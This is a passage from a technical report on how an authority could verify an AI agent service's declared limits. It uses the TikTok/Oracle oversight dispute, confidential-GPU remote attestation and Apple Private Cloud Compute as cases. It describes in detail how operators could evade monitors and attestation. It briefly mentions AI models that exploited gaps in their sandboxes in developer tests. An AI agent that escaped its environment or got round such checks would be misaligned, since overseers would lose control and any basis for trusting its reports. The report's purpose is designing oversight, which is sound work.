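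"Project Texas" was TikTok's public name for measures it adopted voluntarily, including the move to Oracle's cloud. The draft agreement would have gone further and made the measures binding, but the government never signed it.

### How the boundary was supposed to work

Under the draft, a new subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS) would run the app in the United States. The government would approve USDS's three directors, none of whom could have ties to ByteDance. These limits were meant to keep day-to-day control inside the boundary.

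Most personal information about US users would stay in Oracle's US cloud, and TikTok would delete the copies it held abroad. ByteDance could see this "Protected Data" only under written exceptions. Oracle and USDS would monitor every connection between TikTok's US systems and the rest of the internet, and Oracle could block any unexpected connection at its sole discretion. The outbound rule in the agent service has the same purpose, but the operator controls it.

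ByteDance's engineers, including those in China, would keep writing the code. They would send each update to a centre run by Oracle, which would review it before it reached US users. Another firm, the Source Code Inspector, would check Oracle's review. In a document for Maryland legislators, TikTok wrote that Oracle would also compile the source code into an app that phones can run and deliver it to the app stores. This would make it much harder for ByteDance to show Oracle one version of the code and release another, though users would have to trust Oracle unless it also kept a public log of what it released.

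Three more outside bodies would monitor and audit compliance. TikTok would pay them, as Microsoft paid its assessors, but the government would approve them and receive their reports. Anyone with a duty to report would have one day to disclose an actual or suspected violation. For certain violations, the government could order a "temporary stop" to the app, which TikTok called a kill switch.

### Two billion lines of code

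According to Newman, ByteDance told the government in 2022 that the source code contained 2 billion lines. He compared this with about 50 million in Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code never changed, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

Simkins called the comparison misleading because the 2 billion lines included all the code that ran on TikTok's servers as well as on phones. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. He also pointed out that the draft required Oracle to finish its first review within 180 days. Reviewers would scan most of the code automatically, compare copied open-source components with the public originals, and read only selected parts themselves. After the first review, they would need to examine only the code that had changed.

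If one person can read 2,000 lines a day, a three-year review would take about 900 people working without a day off, and a 180-day review about 5,600. Oracle could hardly have planned to do either by hand, which supports Simkins on the method. But automated scanning is best at finding known kinds of mistake, while the government was worried about deliberately disguised code. The Kubernetes scanners described earlier missed many mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

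Reviewing only the changes is a good way to handle such a large codebase if the first review was sound and the changes are few enough to review. Neither Newman's public declaration nor Simkins's reply gives the number of lines that change each week, which would have been more informative than the total number of lines.

Newman also argued that a perfect review would not be enough. TikTok's staff can "heat" a video, or manually boost it so that more people see it, and the code is the same whether they are promoting a concert or Chinese propaganda. Simkins replied that USDS would have to approve each boosting campaign, and that Oracle and an outside monitor would compare the records with TikTok's written policies. These checks would make secret boosting harder, but they would not necessarily reveal why somebody had chosen a particular video. A campaign could satisfy a broadly worded policy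 while serving the Chinese government's purposes.

### Data that would still leave

The draft allowed ByteDance to receive business statistics, certain technical data, and usernames and phone numbers that USDS had first "hashed", or converted into codes that are hard to reverse. It also allowed ByteDance to receive Protected Data for purposes such as emergencies and legal compliance.

Newman considered these exceptions too broad. He wrote that Oracle and the other monitors might see that data had gone to ByteDance but could not tell legitimate transfers from "nefarious" ones. They also could not see what ByteDance did with the data afterwards or what it discussed with Chinese officials.

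Simkins said Newman had greatly exaggerated the flow. ByteDance could take Protected Data only under release rules the government had approved, and network controls would do as much as code review to keep the rest from leaving. These are substantial protections, and Newman's declaration does not really address them. Still, the government could approve a rule releasing data for fraud investigations without being able to tell whether a particular investigation was genuine.

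Newman contrasted this with agreements the government accepts. If a Chinese company invests in a business near a military base, the government can require a fence, a guard who checks identity papers, and a logbook backed by video. An inspector can then determine whether a forbidden person entered. Newman wrote that legitimate and illegitimate activities at TikTok would be "externally indistinguishable".

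### Too few people and too little trust

Newman said monitoring TikTok would take resources "far beyond" what the government and Oracle had. The FBI told the court it had no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring such agreements. Simkins objected that the outside firms would do most of the work at TikTok's expense, as happens under many other agreements. This addresses the concern about staff better than the concern about visibility, because more auditors still would not know what ByteDance had privately agreed with Chinese officials.

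Newman dismissed the power to suspend the app as limited to a short list of mostly obvious violations. Simkins replied that the list included running unreviewed code and failing to control access to Protected Data, and that Oracle could suspend the service itself over problems in the code. The power was therefore broader than Newman suggested, but the government and Oracle could use it only if someone noticed a violation.

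The government did not trust ByteDance, and it would have had to because it could not check everything. Newman cited a *Forbes* report that ByteDance had fired four internal auditors for tracking journalists through their IP addresses. He also cited interviews in which people familiar with TikTok said that staff had shared US users' data on a ByteDance chat system with servers in China. Simkins noted that the agreement was not in force at the time, so the *Forbes* reporting was not evidence that the agreement would have failed. The government could still reasonably consider how ByteDance had behaved without an agreement.

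The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The D.C. Circuit observed that this might reflect the government's limited ability to monitor the app. That is possible, but the government could explain a lack of evidence against an innocent company in the same way. Parts of Newman's declaration, including passages on verification, are blacked out, so outsiders cannot judge his whole case.

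Simkins and Newman disagreed in large part because they were answering different questions. Simkins concluded that the agreement would be effective "if implemented as written", while Newman asked whether the government would find out if it were not implemented that way.

### What the courts decided

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December 2024. It assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied. Under that test, TikTok's proposal would have counted against the law only if it protected national security equally or almost equally well. The court accepted that the proposal would reduce the risk somewhat. But it treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a matter of judgement, not of fact, and said it could "neither fault nor second guess" the government's doubts about monitoring and trust. It would have reached the same result even if every supposed factual dispute had been resolved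 in TikTok's favour.

The Supreme Court unanimously affirmed that decision on 17 January 2025. *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect* (Bomboy, 2025) quotes the Court's conclusion that Congress had found a sale necessary to address "well-supported national security concerns". Both courts let the government act on its own assessment that verification would not work well enough, but neither found that verification was impossible.

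### The joint venture of 2026

After returning to office, Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the law. In September 2025 he declared that a new deal met the law's requirements, and in January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. Fortune (2026) reports that ByteDance holds just under 20% of the venture, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each.

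The joint venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. According to an announcement on Silver Lake's website, the venture will retrain the algorithm on US users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. It will also review the source code on an ongoing basis, "assisted by" Oracle. That sounds like a smaller role than Oracle had in the 2022 draft, which made it responsible for inspecting the code. Oracle also now owns part of the company it helps to check, which ties it to that company more closely than an assessor's fee would.

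The sale reduced ByteDance's control, which code review could not have done. But in 2023 the government had also wanted development of the code and algorithm to move out of China. PolitiFact quotes Nikolas Behar, a cybersecurity expert at the University of San Diego, as saying that the code "is still made in China". That code therefore remains difficult to inspect, even though ByteDance no longer owns most of the business.

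Little is publicly known about the results. On 29 May 2026, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the 2024 law, wrote to Oracle complaining that it had refused repeated requests for briefings. He asked whether Oracle's employees would review any code themselves, whether Oracle would check the joint venture's review, and whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance originally licensed. He requested answers by 18 June. Markey had to ask these basic questions four months after the deal closed, which suggests that outsiders could verify little. PolitiFact notes that the law does not require anyone to disclose the deal's terms.

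In a parallel letter to the joint venture, quoted by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), Markey pointed out that a more thorough review delays updates. The delay matters most for urgent security fixes, because users remain exposed until reviewers finish. But if reviewers approve a fix without checking it thoroughly, somebody could hide malicious code in it.

### From TikTok to an AI agent

The agent service's limits are closer to Newman's fence than to TikTok's data flows. Its operator declares that the agent connects only to the model's interface, so a connection to any other address is a violation whatever its purpose, as is a 65th processor or a command that changes a record. An inspector can check all three limits without reading the agent's code, as long as the database and the cloud company's firewall and quota enforce them. The amount of code would matter much more if the operator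 made a promise about the software's behaviour, such as that the agent never copies unnecessary patient data into a prompt. Reading code would not show how the language model behaves, because that depends on billions of learned numbers.

The permitted connection does raise the same problem as TikTok. Prompts have to carry some data to the model, and a monitor that sees a patient's record in a prompt may not be able to tell whether the agent needed it. An authority worried about this would do better to restrict which records the credential can read than to judge each prompt.

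Constant updates are easier to handle if the authority separates the limits from everything else. The files that set the firewall rule and the database permissions should change rarely, so the authority could require outside approval for each change. The operator could then fix urgent faults in the agent's software without waiting for approval, as long as the deployment system prevented those fixes from altering the limits.

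If the authority distrusts an operator, it could borrow the best feature of the 2022 draft and give another company control of the boundary. The cloud company could keep the rule for outbound traffic in an account that the operator cannot change. This would work less well if the cloud company owned part of the operator. An operator with its own data centres would have to bring in an outside company.

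A sale is a less useful remedy for AI than for TikTok. The government feared what ByteDance might be forced to do, so a different owner could remove much of the risk. But an AI agent may exploit a gap in its environment, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests, no matter who owns the agent. An AI regulator might also get less deference in court than the government got over TikTok, because judges in that case were reviewing a national security decision about a foreign adversary. If the regulator refused a domestic operator because it could not detect violations, it would probably need to show which violations it would miss and why the operator's proposed checks would not find them.

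## A confidential GPU server: what remote attestation proves

An authority that distrusts an operator needs some evidence that the operator cannot write, and remote attestation can supply it. As a machine starts, it records a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Its processor then signs this record with a key that the machine's administrator cannot read. The authority can therefore learn remotely what the machine has loaded, which neither a Terraform file nor a cloud inventory shows.

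The processor can do this because it contains a trusted execution environment, which isolates code and data even from the administrator. On servers, this usually protects a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can normally read their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting the memory and restricting access to it. A virtual machine with this protection is called a confidential virtual machine.

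Suppose the operator of the agent service moves the agent into a confidential virtual machine on a server with an NVIDIA GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the calculation for AI. The agent uses the GPU to read scanned documents and still sends its prompts to the model's interface. The operator also puts a traffic filter inside the virtual machine. The filter allows only connections to 203.0.113.10 on port 443. The authority wants to know whether this filter has loaded.

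### Who does what

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, describes this scheme. It is an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical specifications for the internet. The document defines roles and leaves message formats to each product.

| Role | In the example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The agent's server | Measures its software and signs a report |
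| Endorser | Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU | Vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip |
| Reference value provider | NVIDIA for the GPU's firmware, and whoever approves the agent's software | Supplies the approved fingerprints |
| Verifier | A service that the authority runs or trusts | Checks the report and issues a result |
| Relying party | The authority | Decides what to do with the result |

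One company can hold several roles. NVIDIA makes the GPU, publishes the reference values for its firmware and runs a verification service. An authority that uses all three depends on NVIDIA for everything it learns about the GPU. It could run its own verifier but would still need NVIDIA to certify the chip's key.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways the result can reach the authority. In the passport model, the server gets a result from a verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its report to the authority, which forwards it to a verifier. The background-check model suits the authority better because the operator doesn't choose the verifier or when the check happens.

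### The measurement chain

Each component measures the next one before starting it. In the agent's virtual machine, the processor measures the firmware, which is the first code to run. The firmware measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel measures the system image, a read-only file that contains the filter and the agent's software.

To measure a component, the machine computes its fingerprint with a hash function, written H. One such function, SHA-384, turns a file of any size into 48 bytes. The machine then adds the fingerprint to a running value:

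new value = H(old value || fingerprint of the next component)

The symbol || means joining two values end to end. Starting from V0, a string of zeros, the agent's virtual machine computes:

```
V1 = H(V0 || H(firmware))
V2 = H(V1 || H(kernel))
V3 = H(V2 || H(system image))
```

Software can add to this chain but cannot reset it without restarting the virtual machine. If the operator starts the machine with an image that lacks the filter, the kernel adds that image's fingerprint before running anything in it, so V3 differs from the approved value. Software in the image can add more fingerprints afterwards, but nobody knows a practical way to find ones that would restore the approved value.

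The chain covers only what someone has set up to be measured. If the filter reads its permitted address from a separate, unmeasured file, V3 is the same whether that file lists one address or every address on the internet. The operator therefore has to put the rule inside the system image or measure the rule file as another link in the chain.

The agent must also be unable to change the filter. An agent with administrator rights in the same virtual machine could switch the filter off after launch without affecting V3. The approved image should therefore run the agent under an account that lacks those rights.

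### How the authority learns that the filter has loaded

The authority first obtains a reference value. It reviews the source code of the filter and the rest of the image, or has an assessor do so, then builds the image and computes V3 itself. This works only if the same source always produces exactly the same image. Otherwise, the authority must rely on a signed build record.

Next, it sends the virtual machine a random number. The virtual machine passes this number to the processor, which signs a report containing V3 and the number. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on such a report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificate, the measurement must match the reference value, and the random number must be the one just sent.

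Without the random number, the operator could save a valid report in March and send it again in September. If the authority sends a new number at 10:00:00 and receives the signed report at 10:00:02, it knows that the processor signed the report within those two seconds. A signed timestamp would be simpler, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no trustworthy clock of their own.

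The operator could still run one virtual machine with the filter to answer challenges and another without it to serve customers. To prevent this, the virtual machine can create a key pair at launch, include the public key in the signed report and use the private key for its connections. A hospital that uses the agent can then check that it is connected to the attested machine. This check does not rule out another machine that no customer contacts.

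If every check succeeds, the authority knows that a genuine Intel or AMD processor started a virtual machine with the approved filter and the approved rule. That is a strong configuration check, but the authority still needs an effectiveness test. It could put the live probe from the infrastructure audit into the approved image. If the operator then replaced the probe with one that always passes, V3 would change.

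The filter sends traffic only to 203.0.113.10, but the host computer, which is outside the virtual machine, carries that traffic and could deliver it somewhere else. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* places network connections outside the protected boundary and leaves applications to set up their own secure channels. The agent's software should therefore check the model provider's certificate before sending a prompt.

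### Adding the GPU

The processor's report does not cover the GPU, which needs its own. NVIDIA fixes a private signing key in each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the driver in the virtual machine first agrees on an encryption key with the GPU. Attestation follows, and programs can run on the GPU only after it succeeds. Data then travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU, so the host cannot read it on the way.

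NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. This proof doesn't identify the AI model on the GPU. If the authority cares which model reads the scanned documents, the operator has to include the model file, or at least its fingerprint, in the measured system image.

A verifier should also check which mode the GPU is in. NVIDIA's full confidential mode turns off the performance counters, which measure how the chip is working, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption on but makes the counters available, since engineers need them to tune software.

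### Limits that the report cannot express

Attestation works well for the filter because the filter is software on the machine that produces the report. The operator's other two limits depend largely on things outside that machine.

| Declared limit | What a valid report can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connections only to the model's interface | This virtual machine loaded the filter with the approved rule | Whether the operator's other machines have a filter |
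| At most 64 processors | This machine's software will not start on more than eight processors, if the operator wrote it that way | How many other machines are running |
| Read-only database access | This system image contains only the approved credential | What the database lets that credential do, and who holds others |

Eight valid reports with eight different keys show that the operator has started at least eight such virtual machines. Reports can't rule out others, because a machine that never answers a challenge produces no evidence.

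Counting total use would require a different kind of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates tamper-resistant meters inside AI chips as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to build them, and four more years before enough chips have them. Regulators could in principle sooner use the operation counters already in NVIDIA's H100 GPU. But confidential mode disables these along with the GPU's other performance counters, so an operator could currently hardly offer both operation counts and confidential mode on the same GPU.

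For now, the cloud company's billing records are a better source for the 64-processor limit. Ansari rates them as usable today but notes that each company's records cover only its own customers and machines. An operator could exceed the limit without any one company's records showing it, by renting 64 processors from each of two companies or keeping some in its own building.

The database limit has a similar problem. A database administrator could give the agent's credential permission to change records, and nothing in the virtual machine would change. The authority still has to query the database's own list of permissions.

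In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) find the same difficulty with AI agents in general. An agent's tools, storage and outside services lie wholly or partly outside the attested boundary. If the agent passes a task to a second agent in another account, the second agent needs its own report, and somebody has to verify both. Forough and colleagues conclude that no widely established framework yet covers an agent system from end to end.

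### What can change after launch

In March the authority challenges the agent's virtual machine and gets the right V3. In June an engineer logs in and adds an address to the filter's rule in memory. In September the authority sends a new random number and gets a newly signed report with the same V3, because nothing has measured the filter since launch.

The random number proves only that the signature is new. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have produced the values in a report long before signing them, and that its state may change immediately afterward. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically happening once, at startup. This suits a customer deciding whether to send data to a machine that has just started, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know about the following six months.

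The GPU's firmware is better protected against later changes, since the hardware prevents anyone from modifying it between loading and the next reset. This does not protect the filter, which runs in the virtual machine.

Approved software may also be flawed from the start. NVIDIA says its architecture does not protect against vulnerabilities in applications. If the agent found an unknown flaw in the filter, as OpenAI's models did in the system isolating them, it could reach the internet while every fingerprint still matched.

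Updates create the opposite problem, because a harmless change also alters V3. An operator that updates its system image every week would need 26 new reference values in six months. If the authority is too slow to approve one, the operator has to either run unapproved software or leave a known security hole open. The authority also has to withdraw old values, or the operator could go back to a version with a known hole and still pass.

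The same applies to the software around the GPU. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* tracks reference values by firmware and driver version. It also warns that operators who install version 1.8.0 or later of one firmware package for Hopper GPUs cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. An operator who updates before the authority has approved the new version may therefore be unable to restore the approved one.

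The operator could reduce this work by running the filter in its own small virtual machine and routing all of the agent's traffic through it. The filter would rarely need an update, and the agent's software could change every day without affecting the filter's reference value. But the authority would then need evidence that the agent's machine has no other route out, which would probably have to come from the cloud company's network settings.

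### Restarts, runtime measurement and keys

When each report repeats the value from launch, more frequent challenges help only if the operator also restarts the virtual machine from the approved image. With a restart every 24 hours, a change made in memory lasts at most a day, and about 12 hours on average if it is made at a random time. The authority can tell from the new key pair created at each launch that the machine has restarted. An engineer could still repeat the change after every restart, so restarts work much better against forgotten changes than against deliberate ones.

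Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer on the machine that forces a restart if regular, fresh results from a verifier stop arriving. They present it as a defence against malware that blocks updates. An authority could use the same design to prevent an operator from refusing to answer challenges while continuing to run the machine.

Runtime measurement records the change itself. Whenever the running system loads a program or a settings file, it extends the chain and logs what it added. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and checks that it ends at the signed value. If an engineer loads a wider rule and restores the old one two hours later, both events stay in the chain. Checks every three days would have only a 2.8% chance of catching the wider rule while it was in place, but the next attestation would reveal it however briefly it lasted.

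Runtime measurement requires more work from the verifier. Programs load in a different order on different days, so no single reference value will match, and the verifier has to compare each log entry with a list of approved files. Runtime measurement also misses changes that don't involve loading a measured file. For example, an attacker who exploits a flaw to alter the filter directly in memory may leave no log entry.

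The authority can act on the results by controlling keys. In the NVIDIA architecture, the virtual machine requests from an outside key service a secret, such as the key that decrypts an AI model. The key service passes the machine's evidence to a verifier, which compares it with the reference values and consults the chip makers' services where necessary. The machine receives the secret only if the evidence passes.

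For the agent service, the secret could be the database credential. A virtual machine that started without the filter would never receive the credential, so it could not read any records. The model provider could apply the same condition to its API key. This would give the operator a practical reason to keep the filter, beyond the risk that an inspector might notice it was missing.

A machine that has received a secret keeps it, even if somebody later changes its software. The key service should therefore issue credentials that expire quickly and require new attestation for each renewal. If credentials last one hour and the system measures changes as it runs, a machine with a widened rule loses access to the database within an hour.

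Keys could partly substitute for the missing processor count. If each approved virtual machine will not start on more than eight processors, and the key service supports at most eight machines at a time, no more than 64 processors can use the database through those credentials. The operator could still use other machines for other work.

All of this depends on who runs the key service. An operator that runs its own can give the credential to any machine, so the database's owner, the model provider or a company that the authority has approved would be a better choice.

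### How many GPUs, at what cost

Claims about confidential GPUs go out of date quickly. The May 2026 survey by Forough and colleagues lists performance with large language models as an open problem and covers only one NVIDIA chip, the H100, although NVIDIA's documents describe two newer generations.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs in one server | Not encrypted |
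| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Rubin | 72 GPUs in one rack | Within the protected boundary |

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so protection must extend to several. Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic among the GPUs. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches that connect them.

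NVIDIA's documents do not fully agree on when Blackwell gained its eight-GPU mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025. But a customer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, could not get the links between GPUs to work and was told that support would come in a later release. A customer then confirmed that eight B200 GPUs worked with driver version 590. The chip probably supported the mode before the software did. A regulator should therefore ask for the exact driver and firmware versions, because the chip's name alone does not show what an operator can attest.

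NVIDIA now presents the Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single protected domain. For smaller systems, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one way of deploying confidential software, requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. An operator with an eight-GPU host therefore cannot protect two GPUs for the agent and use the other six for ordinary work. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that "support status changes quickly", so these details may soon be out of date.

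The loss of speed from confidential mode is fairly small. NVIDIA tested a server with B300 GPUs with the mode on and off, using a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Across 14 combinations of text length and number of simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced the amount of text the server produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%.

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations lost 2% or less. The company ran the test itself, on one model, with software it had helped to adapt. Work that sends many small tasks to the GPU would probably lose more, since each task adds a fixed overhead. Still, a loss of about 4% is not a strong reason for an operator to refuse attestation.

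### Which AI companies use it

Several large AI companies have adopted confidential computing for at least some products. IT-Online reports that Google has announced a version of Gemini that runs on customers' premises with Blackwell's confidential mode. SpaceX's AI division and Dell use the technology to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on customers' machines. NVIDIA says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests from Apple devices, will expand to NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud.

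Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. He also cites Anthropic's published design for confidential inference, but the publication doesn't establish that Anthropic runs a service on that design.

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, in which 75% of more than 600 IT leaders said their organisations were adopting confidential computing. Only 18% had it in production, and the other 57% were still piloting or testing it.

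These products protect customers and model owners from whoever runs the machines. When Google puts Gemini in a bank's data centre, Google wants proof that the bank cannot copy the weights, and the bank wants proof that Google cannot read its data. A regulator, by contrast, may have to check the same party that wrote the software and controls the machine.

The difference is clearest in NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of advanced models run them on whole servers owned by someone else. NVIDIA announced it on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA places the server's owner outside the trusted boundary, while the developer's host software and administrators "remain trusted". A regulator checking the developer would therefore have to trust the developer's own software and administrators.

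Confidential virtual machines suit a regulator better because they also protect the software inside from the host's administrators. But the operator still builds the system image and could include a way for its engineers to log in. The authority should check for this when it reviews the image, and preferably approve only images that don't allow logins by the operator's engineers. NVIDIA does not offer the technology as proof of compliance, and notes that it "does not certify a workload by itself".

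### When the operator owns the server

Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine attestation. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to resist what Nertney and Mandakolathur call basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device that records traffic between chips, but they list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

This is a reasonable position for the ordinary cloud customer. The person with access to the server is usually a technician at a large cloud company, who would have to act in a guarded building and against the employer's interests. The company would lose a lot of business if customers found out.

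An operator that owns its servers faces none of these obstacles. It can work on a machine in its own building for months, unnoticed, and it may gain directly from a false report. Ansari's *Beyond Training* lists subverting attestation and lying about which model is running among the things a hostile deployer might do. The authority could receive a report with a valid signature, the right fingerprint and the right random number, and be unable to tell from it that somebody had tampered with the server.

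Birkholz and colleagues recognise the same problem, noting that an organisation may trust a device on its own premises but not an identical device that belongs to somebody else. They suggest that the verifier could accept reports only from devices whose keys it already holds, instead of from every genuine chip of a given make. For an authority, this would mean keeping a register of the operator's servers.

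Site inspection would make such a register much more useful. An inspector could record each server's key and location and seal its case. Later visits should be unpredictable to the operator, and the inspector could use them to look for broken seals and missing machines and to count any unregistered ones. This would also help with the 64-processor limit, since an unregistered server in the same room is easy to see.

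Inspection cannot make tampering impossible. In his hardware study, Ansari argues that it only needs to ensure that tampering leaves signs an inspector can find, which is the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. Seals and cameras can meet this standard against many companies, but they are less convincing against a state, which may be able to replace a seal without leaving a trace. An inspector who visits one building also learns nothing about servers in another.

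If the agent runs on a cloud company's servers, the operator has no access to the hardware and would need help from that company's staff to tamper with it. A signature does not show where a machine is, so the authority can ask the cloud company to confirm that the chip that signed the report is in its data centre. The authority then relies on two companies not to collude, which is usually safer than relying on one.

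Hosting adds much less when the AI developer is also the cloud company. Google develops Gemini and runs Google Cloud, so hosting Gemini there would leave the hardware in the hands of the company under inspection. The authority would have to inspect Google's data centres or require a competitor to host the servers, which would give the competitor physical access to the machines that hold Google's model.

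## Apple Private Cloud Compute: public records of what a server fleet runs

An authority that relies on attestation has to approve a new reference value for every update, and it learns nothing about machines it never challenges. Since 2024, Apple has dealt with both problems differently in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a fleet of servers that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, such as summarising an email. Apple promises to use each request only to produce the answer, to delete it afterwards, and to keep even its own administrators from reading it. Users' devices enforce part of this promise by refusing to send data to a server unless its software appears in a public log.

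### How the device decides

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a device checks servers before sending them a request. A load balancer, which spreads work across the fleet, offers the device a small group of servers. The device checks that each server has a valid certificate and that its attested fingerprints match a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can decrypt it. The load balancer and other machines that relay the request cannot read it.

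If one server in a fleet of 1,000 runs altered software, an inspector who challenges 50 at random has a 5% chance of picking it. In PCC, every request includes a check of the server's software, so the altered server can't read any requests, even if it is missing from Apple's inventory. A server running publicly listed software could still pass decrypted data to one running unlisted software, but only if the listed software did so, and researchers can examine that software.

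PCC also makes it harder to change a server after launch. Only code that Apple has signed and the hardware has measured can run, and nobody can add more while the server is running. Apple left out remote shells, the tools administrators use to log in and type commands, and gives its staff only a fixed set of logs and performance figures. The engineer in the earlier example who widened the agent's filter in June could not have logged in. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the approved software might still gain access.

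Apple designed the system to keep its servers from telling users apart, so that attackers can't steer one person's requests to a compromised server. Each request passes through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address, and carries a token that shows the user is authorised without identifying them. The same design would help an inspector, because an operator couldn't give test requests special treatment without recognising them.

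However, Apple writes the software on both the devices and the servers, so users depend on Apple to leave the check in place. A regulator would be better off if the operator's customers or another company supplied the checking software.

### How the log exposes a change

The log is append-only, which means that Apple can add entries but cannot alter or remove one without leaving evidence. Logs of this kind usually use a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of all the entries into a single value, the root. With the hash function H from the previous section, a log of four releases would look like this:

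```
h1 = H(R1)    h2 = H(R2)    h3 = H(R3)    h4 = H(R4)
a  = H(h1 || h2)            b  = H(h3 || h4)
root = H(a || b)
```

If Apple altered R2 after publishing the root, h2, a and the root would all change, and anyone who had kept the old root would notice. Apple can prove to a device that R3 is in the log by supplying only h4 and a, because the device can compute the other hashes it needs. For a log with a million entries, 20 such values are enough.

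When releases R5 and R6 arrive, the new root is H(root || H(h5 || h6)). An observer who holds the old root needs only one more value to confirm that the new log contains the old one unchanged. A regulator could therefore monitor years of updates by storing a few bytes for each.

A dishonest operator could hide a malicious release from researchers by keeping two logs, showing devices one that includes the release and researchers one that omits it. Omitting the release from a single shared log would achieve little, because devices would refuse the servers running it. Each of the two logs would look consistent by itself, but their roots would differ. If the operator signs its roots, anyone who obtains both signed roots has proof of the deception. Apple bans such conflicting views in the public website certificate logs that its devices accept.

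But someone has to compare the roots, so some logs use witnesses, which are outside servers that check each new root against the last one and sign it. *Hardening witnesses with confidential computing*, from transparency.dev, describes running a witness on attested hardware so that outsiders can also check the witness's code.

Apple logs each release and starts using it without waiting for outside approval. It publishes the software within 90 days, or sooner if the related updates come out first. An operator that followed the same rule and released a version every week could put a dozen more into service before researchers could inspect the first. Releasing software without advance approval avoids delays, but outsiders may discover a harmful release only after it has done damage.

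### From Apple's data centres to Google's

At launch, PCC ran only on servers Apple had built around its own chips. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). In June, Apple extended PCC to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved.

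One company now writes the software and another owns the building, which makes it harder to tamper with the hardware secretly than when Apple did both. For components that could leak user data, attestation must trace back to at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. The ledger resembles the register of servers suggested earlier for site inspections, but it covers only PCC machines.

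Apple relies on both the confidential virtual machine and a requirement that the host's software be open to inspection to keep the host out. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies developed an open-source version of that software for this purpose.

The Google servers did not have all of these protections from the start. Apple said in June that they would be "gradually ramping" towards the complete set over the summer, but did not list what was missing. If an authority had been told in July that a service ran on PCC, it would have had to ask whose data centre the service was in to know whether some protections might be missing.

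Apple checks its own hardware through a separate process. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the case and examines the server again when it arrives, with an outside observer present. The *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* contains an auditor's opinion that Apple's controls over this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026, before the move to Google's cloud. The auditor did not examine physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers, nor the integrity of Apple's AI services. Only Apple, its security researchers and its business customers may rely on the report, so a regulator would need its own terms to do so.

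### What researchers can inspect, and what they found

Anyone with a suitable Mac can inspect most of PCC's software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment, in which a researcher can check the log's consistency, start a published release in a virtual machine, send it requests and modify it. Apple has also released the source code of some important components, including the one that checks attestations on users' devices. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on the servers, and up to $100,000 for getting a server to run unattested code.

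Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed independent test so far, described in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They then tampered with the tokens that give a device access to PCC. When they overwrote the signature on the longer-lived token that shows a device is eligible with zeros, the server still accepted the token, although the published source code includes a check of that signature. They could also use "one-time" tokens two to five times.

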